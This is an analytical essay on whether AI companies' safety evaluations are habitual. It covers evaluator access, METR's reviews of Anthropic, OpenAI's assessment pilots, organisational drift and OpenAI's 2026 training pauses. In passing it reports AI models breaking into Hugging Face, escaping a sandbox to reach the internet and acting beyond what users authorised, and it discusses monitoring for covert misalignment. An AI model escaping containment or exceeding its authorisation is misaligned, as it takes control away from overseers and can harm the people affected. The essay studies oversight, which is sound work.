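Outside evaluators who test a model have different needs than an auditor who studies the company. Charnock and colleagues divide the evaluators' needs into access to the model, information about it and time.

Access to the model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, evaluators send the model prompts and read its outputs, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators examine all of the model's internal workings and train it further. The company can also give evaluators information about its training data, its own test results and its safeguards. Evaluators' time with a model ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less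 than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, which they match to the Code's three standards of "appropriate" access. The access levels are separate from the assurance levels above.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
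| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

More access mainly reduces the chance of missing a dangerous ability, but it also helps evaluators avoid false alarms, because they can rerun a surprising test. More access also brings a risk of leaks and creates work for the company. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage both problems with practices from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site document rooms and a dedicated contact for evaluators. They also want evaluators to keep access to a model version after the company has replaced it, so that others can repeat the test.

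The taxonomy is useful for judging how much a company lets outsiders do, but much less useful for judging the company's culture. An evaluator with AL3 access could examine every number inside Heron and still not know whether anyone at the company would delay the launch over what she found.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with varying levels of access, so its reviews give some idea of what access adds. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour the company didn't intend. Its main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm.

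METR published its response to this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They had access only to the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. Its feedback led only to small changes that did not affect the conclusions.

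METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because it thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

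METR's agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If the risk is low because the models are limited, the next model could raise it even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same. The review shows that reading a single confidential document can change an expert's opinion, but reviewers who only read a document can't tell whether it leaves something out.

METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its February claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development.

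For METR's next, much deeper review of that subject, Anthropic gave it internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was responsible for much of the increase. The estimate is rough, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which also reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

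METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed from this work in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An outsider could hardly reach such a finding from public documents. It also bears on culture, because an assessor can then ask who at Anthropic judged the models to be below the threshold and whether anyone disagreed.

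METR's three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, published in October, found gaps in coverage.

Inviting assessors can help before they find anything, as Anthropic learned when it came across its fourth break-in while gathering material for METR.

### The terms on which companies let assessors in

Anthropic and OpenAI have since set different terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees can publish on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, subject to limited redactions for material such as customer data and details of how the models are built.

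Sam Altman promised the same level of access at OpenAI in September, but the agreements that OpenAI announced in November fall well short of it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests of alignment and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

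thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of OpenAI's four pilots checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. So even if all four go well, they will mostly produce evidence about models and tests. The follow-up that OpenAI and Transluce intend for early 2027 may be more relevant, since it would include information on how test results inform decisions to release a model. That is the fourth criterion of habitual evaluation.

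The assessors' capacity is also limited. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They initially had two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one of the researchers described as often wrong or overconfident.

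A longer stay helps only so much. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. Krell is probably right about a full audit, but six people could still do a decent job of answering one narrower question, such as whether Anthropic completed every test it promised before its last three releases.

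### Staff who rehearse their answers

A company that knows assessors are coming can tell staff what to say, or offer only the most loyal people for interview. The NRC therefore chooses the people itself, picking focus-group members at random from one part of the plant. It also assigns two assessors to lead the groups, which makes it easier to see whether a finding depends on who asked the questions.

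Random selection can greatly improve an assessor's chance of reaching staff who have seen a problem. Suppose six of the 40 people who work on Heron's tests have seen a manager dismiss a bad result. An assessor who picks ten of the 40 at random has about an 85% chance of including at least one of the six. If the company picks the ten, that chance may be zero.

OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research is closer to letting the company choose whom assessors speak to. OpenAI approves a list of staff, and if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. According to Head Topics, OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Even then, the company learns who wants to talk. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging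 Face breach, so the remaining staff have a reason to be careful.

According to thezvi, Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, but evidence about culture is mostly what staff say. If an evaluator told Apollo that her manager had asked her to stop testing early, there might be no other proof.

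Random selection by the assessor appears to be untried at AI companies. Until someone tries it, the best protection is records that date from before staff could prepare for the assessment, such as compute logs from months earlier.

### Assessors who depend on the company

Financial auditors usually take fees from the companies they audit, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The AI evaluators have partly avoided this conflict of interest. METR relies on donations and accepts no fees, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides the devices and workspace. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

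An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to work inside it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a real check because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit.

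The criticism of METR's position is fair, but METR's record so far counts against its being lenient with Anthropic. METR rejected the company's argument in May, criticised its evidence in October and suggested in November that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. Nobody can know what METR would have written about a company it had no ties to. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger, since METR can publish a criticism but can't make Anthropic act on it.

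Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait for a set period before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose a nonprofit body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as a similar body does for the auditors of American public companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part, and the terms still differ from one evaluator to the next. The oversight body appears to be only a proposal.

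### Findings that stay confidential

When a company has good reason to keep findings secret, the usual remedy is for assessors to see everything relevant and then tell the public whether the secrecy affected their conclusions. METR has used this approach repeatedly. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot that also involved Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes.

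The November work on Anthropic was less satisfactory because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. METR disclosed the redactions, so readers know that important evidence exists, but they have to trust METR about what it shows.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks such trust is premature. Auditing works when experts agree on how to check a claim, but they have not yet agreed on how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Until they do, she wants the evidence to be public so that other researchers can debate it.

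Her argument is strong for research on loss of control, though publishing everything could expose weaknesses that attackers would use. The argument applies more easily to culture and capacity. Publishing how many days evaluators had, what share of planned tests they finished and how many objections executives overruled would rarely help anyone build a weapon. Companies may find such figures embarrassing or commercially sensitive, but they could publish most of them fairly safely.

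Transluce's pilot uses another remedy, sending the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so that people with authority see the results even when the public can't. This matters especially for models that OpenAI uses only internally, because Transluce may not publish results about them and the law applies least to them.

### Findings that go out of date

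METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, just over 16 weeks earlier. By the time of the review, Anthropic had already released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast, findings about their abilities will go out of date in roughly half the time.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They would periodically study slow-changing things such as governance and safety culture in depth, add reviews after a new release or serious incident, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily. Parts of this are under way. Amodei has committed Anthropic to ongoing access, while OpenAI's pilots last six weeks with Transluce and four months with Apollo. METR states which models or dates its reviews cover, so a careful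 reader can tell when one is old, but automatic expiry seems to be untried.

Culture usually changes more slowly than models do, so an annual review of culture may be enough in a quiet year. But it can change quickly when key people leave. An auditor of Heron's developer could specify that her conclusions expire if the head of evaluation resigns, the evaluation team loses a third of its staff, or executives launch a model before its tests have finished.

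## How norms and resources come apart inside a company

An auditor at Heron's developer might find a well-funded team that no longer believes in its work, or a committed team with almost no resources. Either would be a problem because a company needs both culture and capacity.

### Why a company needs both

The argument that habitual evaluation needs both has five premises:

1. Evaluation is habitual only if tests start by default, survive deadlines and reach someone who can act on the results.
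2. A test that can detect a dangerous ability takes skilled people, time, computing power and access to the model.
3. However detailed a company's rules are, people still have to make decisions that the rules don't settle. They decide how hard to push a model that seems harmless, whether an unclear result counts as a pass, and whether a deadline justifies an exception.
4. Shortly before a launch the quicker option is tempting, and outsiders can rarely see which option people chose.
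5. Unless staff share norms that favour testing, they will choose the quicker option often enough to break the habit.

Capacity is necessary if premises 1 and 2 are true, and culture is also necessary if premises 3 to 5 are true as well. The premises don't show that having both is enough, since a committed and well-funded team can still miss something, as Anthropic did when nobody checked that its test environments were sealed.

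Premise 2 is hard to dispute. A devoted team can manage for a while by working weekends and borrowing processors, but this won't become a habit because it ends when people are exhausted. Premises 4 and 5 are more doubtful because they hold only if nobody else can monitor these decisions or take them over, and a law or software might make either possible.

### Whether law can replace culture

Drug companies run clinical trials because regulators won't approve a drug without them. The trials would go on even if every manager thought they were a waste of money. A law could do the same for AI models by specifying the tests, the minimum time for them and the fine for skipping one.

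This objection is partly right. A law can provide the trigger and force a company to pay for staff and compute, but effort is harder to require. An inspector can easily check that evaluators spent 20 working days on Heron, but it is harder to check whether they spent those days trying to make it succeed at something dangerous.

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a legal duty can fail in practice. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for overseeing the work, but Boeing employees acting as its representatives did much of the safety analysis. When FAA engineers raised concerns about the process, the agency's managers overruled them. Two of the aircraft later crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed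 their noses down.

A supporter of regulation could reply that the regulator in this case was just weak. Inspectors with enough skill and independence could rerun Heron's tests themselves, and what the company's staff believed would then matter much less. That seems correct, but the inspectors would need the same norms. They would have to treat an unclear result as a reason to wait, even when a minister wanted the launch to go ahead. So either the company or the regulator needs these norms.

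Few regulators could evaluate frontier systems today. Barkett and colleagues point out that people learn to do this mostly by building such systems, so the expertise is concentrated inside the developers. The law also leaves gaps that only a willing company will fill. In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI wrote that its safety framework also covers practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and that it doesn't depend on the compute thresholds in the legal framework. A company that tested only because the law required it would not test models below those thresholds.

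### Whether an automatic gate can replace culture

Suppose Heron's developer writes software that blocks the release of any model until every required test has finished and every score is below a limit. This would work even if no manager cared about safety. It would mostly prevent skipped tests, and it's clearly better than relying on a tired person to remember them.

Someone still has to choose the limits, and good ones may not exist. Anthropic (2026), explaining why it had rewritten its safety framework, reported that the thresholds it had set in advance were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models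 are available by the time such studies finish.

A gate needs a clear pass or fail, and the most important cases may not have one. The company can program the gate to block a model whenever there is doubt, but then it will block nearly everything. Or the company can let a person decide the doubtful cases, but that person will need the norms that the gate was supposed to replace. A gate will also pass a model whose score is low only because the evaluator didn't test it thoroughly, as when the limit is 30% and the evaluator stops eliciting once Heron reaches 29%.

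Automatic controls can fail as well. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to Doan's *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*, a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the training run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff took more than two hours to stop it by hand. OpenAI has since built a central system that cuts off a job's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). The control that failed was on training rather than release, but a release gate could fail in the same way, and the company would then depend on staff willing to interrupt expensive work.

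At OpenAI, people decide whether to release a model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group only recommends safeguards, and senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendation.

Gates and written rules are still useful because they can strengthen a norm that staff already partly accept. Anthropic calls its framework an "internal forcing function" and says the framework pushed it to develop better filters to block help with biological weapons, which it needed to meet its own standard. This is the company's own assessment, but it's decent evidence that a written commitment can create capacity, because Anthropic links a specific safeguard to a specific rule.

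### Committed staff without the means

The people who care most about testing rarely control the launch date or the compute. A product team can usually support a request for more compute with a revenue forecast, while evaluators can only point to a risk that may never materialise. If the evaluators lose the argument, they run a weaker test in the time they have left, and the model passes. The shortage is then hard to see, because the passing result makes the same budget look sufficient the next year.

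The best-known example is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company announced in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. When he resigned earlier that month, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

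It's fairly likely that the team was short of compute. It's less clear whether OpenAI had already broken its promise, because the promise had no yearly schedule and less than a year had passed. OpenAI dissolved the team that same month, so nobody can find out whether it would have received the rest. The team's experience is good evidence of how safety work can lose out when teams compete for resources. But we can learn little from it about whether OpenAI's evaluations were thorough enough, because the team researched future systems and didn't run the tests before each launch.

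In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests for GPT-4o, which launched that May, into a single week, and had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew the results. An unnamed member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests took a week and admitted that this wasn't the best way to do them, but said the time had been sufficient. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

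The GPT-4o case is stronger evidence than most because OpenAI and its critics roughly agree on what happened. They disagree about whether a week of testing was enough. A week is well short of the 20 business days that the EU's Code later gave as appropriate. GPT-4o caused no catastrophe, but that doesn't show the testing was adequate, since a badly tested model could also have caused none.

A company can protect evaluators by reserving compute for them, so they don't have to argue for it before every launch. OpenAI has now reserved "substantial compute" for continuous attacks on its own training environment, according to a statement in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026). But its Superalignment team also had reserved compute, and a reservation helps only if someone can insist on it when another team wants the processors.

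### Thorough tests that change nothing

A company can also have the opposite problem, with plenty of tests that nobody acts on. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how this happens. Organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them, and having them brings legitimacy and support. But following these structures closely often interferes with daily work, so organisations tend to keep the structures and work more or less as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Organisations also tend to avoid looking closely at the gap. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, because people generally assume their colleagues are acting in good faith.

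Heron's developer could decouple its testing from its launch decisions without anyone intending it. Regulators, customers and journalists expect a frontier company to test, so the developer hires a large team and publishes a 200-page system card. A different group sets the launch date in a meeting that no evaluator attends. The evaluators are well funded and proud of their work, and outsiders are impressed, but nobody has arranged for a bad result to affect the launch.

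*Framing the Capacity to Do and Use Evaluation* (Cousins et al., 2014) distinguishes an organisation's capacity to do evaluation from its capacity to use it. Doing evaluation takes skills, methods, money and time, while using it requires decision-makers to understand the findings and have some routine for acting on them. An AI company can buy much of the capacity to do evaluation with a few hires and a large cloud budget, but the capacity to use it takes longer to acquire. Executives have to know what a model's score on a hacking test means and think beforehand about what they would do if it doubled.

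A company can use a test result without stopping a launch, for example by restricting the model to certain customers or adding a filter. Cousins and colleagues also count what people learn from taking part in an evaluation as a use. An engineer who spends a month helping to test Heron may train the next model differently, and no release decision will show it. An outsider who only counts delays will underestimate how much a company uses its tests.

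No public case at a frontier developer clearly fits this pattern. Barkett and colleagues claim that red-team findings may lack the authority to change outcomes, but they don't identify a launch where this happened. The absence of cases isn't very reassuring, because a company that ignores its test results and one whose models are safe would both test thoroughly and then launch, and outsiders would struggle to tell them apart.

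OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is at least one good counterexample. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, tests showed that it was less lazy than earlier models and kept going when a task got difficult, but was worse at staying within what users had authorised. OpenAI had to weigh an improvement that customers would like against a fault they might not notice, which takes the capacity to use test results as well as to produce them.

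### One team with its own norms

Companies often hire people who worry about AI risk and put them together in a safety team, which makes sense because the work is specialised. But everyone else may assume that safety is the team's job. The team's warnings also have to pass through managers with other priorities, and may end up as a line in a summary. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work keeps information from the people who need it, even if nobody hides anything.

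Leike's account of OpenAI fits this well. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. Sam Altman publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

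A team like this can be influential as long as the chief executive listens to its leader, but it can lose that influence within weeks. After Leike and Sutskever left, OpenAI folded the team into its broader research.

Something similar may have happened in August 2026. Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*, citing CTech, reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models. OpenAI replied that it had distributed the work among other teams. The change could remedy structural secrecy if it made more engineers feel responsible for testing, but it could also make testing everyone's second priority. An outsider can't tell which from the announcement, but an auditor could ask for the old team's list of duties and check whether each one now has a named owner with as much authority as before.

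### Testimony from people who quit

Much of the evidence for this split comes from people who resigned, and they aren't a random sample. People who think the company handles safety well are less likely to leave over it, and those who leave for a better salary rarely publish their reasons. People who quit in protest also have a reason to remember events in a way that justifies quitting. Leike also joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, within weeks of resigning.

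The evidence is also biased in the company's favour. Until 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose their equity if they criticised it, so the early record probably contains too little criticism. Staff who stay have shares and careers to protect. Sutskever and Leike, who led the same team, left in the same week but gave the public nearly opposite impressions. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that is safe and beneficial. He may have believed this or just been polite.

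Barkett and colleagues suggest reading all these accounts together, on the same timeline as policy changes and rival launches. Agreement between independent accounts would be some confirmation, but these accounts aren't very independent. Former colleagues talk to one another and read one another's posts, so five similar complaints from one team may be only slightly stronger evidence than two.

Specific claims deserve more weight than general ones because they are easier to check. If former employees say that leaders refused their requests for processors, the company could disprove it with its own records, and not trying would be some evidence that the claim is true. A claim that the culture is broken is much harder to check, even when it comes from someone as well placed as David Robinson. An assessor with inside access could also correct for much of the selection bias in former employees'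 public accounts by interviewing a random sample of everyone who left in the past two years, including those who left quietly.

### Gradual drift

Vaughan's best-known idea comes from her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The night before, engineers from the company that made the shuttle's boosters had argued against launching, but managers overruled them. The forecast was below freezing, and the engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail in the cold.

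Vaughan wanted to know why competent people thought the Challenger launch was safe. As Barkett and colleagues summarise, engineers had found and openly documented erosion on the O-rings after earlier flights, but the damage seemed more acceptable each time the shuttle came back. At first the engineers had to show that a flight was safe, but by January 1986 people who wanted to delay had to show that it was unsafe. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which departures from a safety rule come to seem normal because no disaster has followed.

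Drift differs from decoupling, in which a company keeps its rule unchanged but carries on its work separately. In drift, people change their idea of what the rule requires, so they no longer notice that they are departing from it. They can do this while following every procedure and signing every form, which is why Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules would be enough.

They argue that four causes of drift are already present in AI development: pressure to ship, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and oversight that loses its independence. They cite a review of 33 studies in five industries, including oil and healthcare, that found normalisation in every one. This suggests that drift is common, but not that it usually ends in disaster. They chose their three case studies, which include *Challenger* and the 737 MAX, because investigators had documented them well,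 and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often drift leads to failure. They concede that, for AI, "consistency is not proof", since a company that is sensibly learning from experience also revises its rules.

The most useful part of their paper is a proposal for telling learning from drift. If a company is learning, its policy changes should follow new information about safety, whereas if it is drifting, they should follow competitive events and the rules should become more permissive over time.

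In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

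OpenAI didn't dispute that testing had become shorter, so the disagreement is about why. Its explanation is plausible, since automation does save time. But some parts of testing can't be sped up, such as a single long attempt at a hard task, and a week of testing might well miss an ability that took testers two months to find in GPT-4. Together with the GPT-4o launch, the report is probably the best public evidence of drift in evaluation itself, though nobody has counted what the shorter tests missed, which would make the evidence much stronger.

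### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic (2026) publishes a detailed log of changes to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The table applies the proposal from Barkett and colleagues to some of the main changes. The third column is a rough judgement.

| Version | Change | Direction | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between evaluations instead of three | Looser | Rushed elicitation makes tests worse |
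| 2.1, March 2025 | A new weapons threshold, and a fresh look at thresholds whenever safeguards go up | Tighter | Greater clarity |
| 2.2, May 2025 | A security standard that excludes more kinds of insider | Looser | A minor revision |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No commitment to pause, but regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Both | Ambiguous tests, the political climate, and safeguards that one company can't achieve alone |
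| 3.2, April 2026 | A say over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board | Tighter | None in the log |

The 2024 change shows how hard it is to identify drift. Anthropic had finished a round of evaluations three days late because its teams wanted to improve their elicitation, and it responded by lengthening the interval between evaluations by three months. This could mean that the company broke a rule and then relaxed it, or that it found the rule was producing hurried tests and fixed it. Anthropic also disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques and began to track such gaps, which looks like learning.

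The timing of version 2.2 is more suspicious. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first put the standard into effect, which is when a strict rule starts to cost money.

Much more controversially, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original policy as requiring Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And some of the protections that the most capable models would need might be impossible for one company to build.

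Competition was also part of the reason. Firstpost reported that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, had cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quoted an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word.

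In April, Anthropic clarified in response to readers' questions that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Every company has that freedom. The old commitment mattered because it was supposed to bind Anthropic when pausing was inconvenient.

This change counts partly as drift under the criterion Barkett and colleagues propose, since Anthropic itself connects it with competition. But it doesn't much resemble what Vaughan found at NASA, where people relaxed their standards without noticing. Anthropic changed its policy openly, in one step, and published its reasons. It seems more accurate to call this a deliberate retreat than drift, though it could still be a mistake. The change also affects what the company does after a test more than whether it tests. The new policy requires a risk report every three to six months, so Anthropic may now publish more about its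 evaluations while promising less about how it will act on them.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

A few months after Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, OpenAI paused training twice. OpenAI's framework still contained a comparable commitment, which requires adequate safeguards during development once a model reaches the highest risk level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its framework. OpenAI said a model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

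Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company cited the July break-in at Hugging Face and the Astra results as the causes. It reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used extra compute equal to about 20% of the compute used by the work it monitored.

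OpenAI paused its frontier training a second time after the model escaped on 20 September through a configuration error. It set teams of its own AI agents to look for other weaknesses. The agents found no easy way to reach the internet without the monitors noticing, but they did find previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but decided not to continue training the model that had escaped.

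The August pause arguably reflected a norm. Astra had nothing to do with the Hugging Face break-in, so the evidence about Astra came from a test. OpenAI had committed to safeguards during development in 2025, well before the break-in, and it paused when it couldn't rule out the danger, without waiting for proof. In this instance, at least, OpenAI put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, whereas Barkett and colleagues claim that at AI companies the burden now falls on people who urge caution, as it did at NASA.

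But the Astra announcement came only 17 days after OpenAI had disclosed the break-in, when the whole industry was watching. No one can know whether the same result would have had the same effect in a quiet month. OpenAI also admitted that before the summer it hadn't monitored every training run in which a model could use tools, a large gap in its precautions that an incident exposed. The September pause was plainly a response to an incident, and it was probably also easier because the heads of several rival companies had by then called for a slowdown.

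Responding to an incident is compatible with good norms. Reason's learning culture consists largely of making big changes after something goes wrong, and a company with worse norms might have fixed the configuration error and resumed training the same afternoon. The August pause is moderately good evidence that test results can slow OpenAI down, and the September one is good evidence that it takes escapes seriously. Neither is good evidence of a habit yet. For that, OpenAI would have to pause over another unclear result, in a year without a famous break-in, while a competitor is about to launch.

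The pauses are also relevant to Anthropic's argument about competitors. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work for two weeks and then for another eleven days, and it remained one of the leading companies. So a single developer can pause briefly and stay competitive. Anthropic's old commitment could have required a much longer pause, lasting until the company had built protections that might not be possible yet. OpenAI's experience provides little evidence about whether any developer could stay competitive through a pause that long.

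OpenAI has tried to make its caution last by writing it into procedure. It now requires safety reviews before internal use and before release. These reviews are close to what Barkett and colleagues recommend, that a model advance only when there is positive evidence that it is safe. For training, OpenAI treats full safety cases of the kind used in aviation as an aspiration for now.

Barkett and colleagues' second condition is that the people who can halt a model should be independent of the people who want to ship it. OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't meet this condition, because the company's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The board committee that oversees these decisions could make up for this if it hears about a disputed result before launch and is willing to use its authority.
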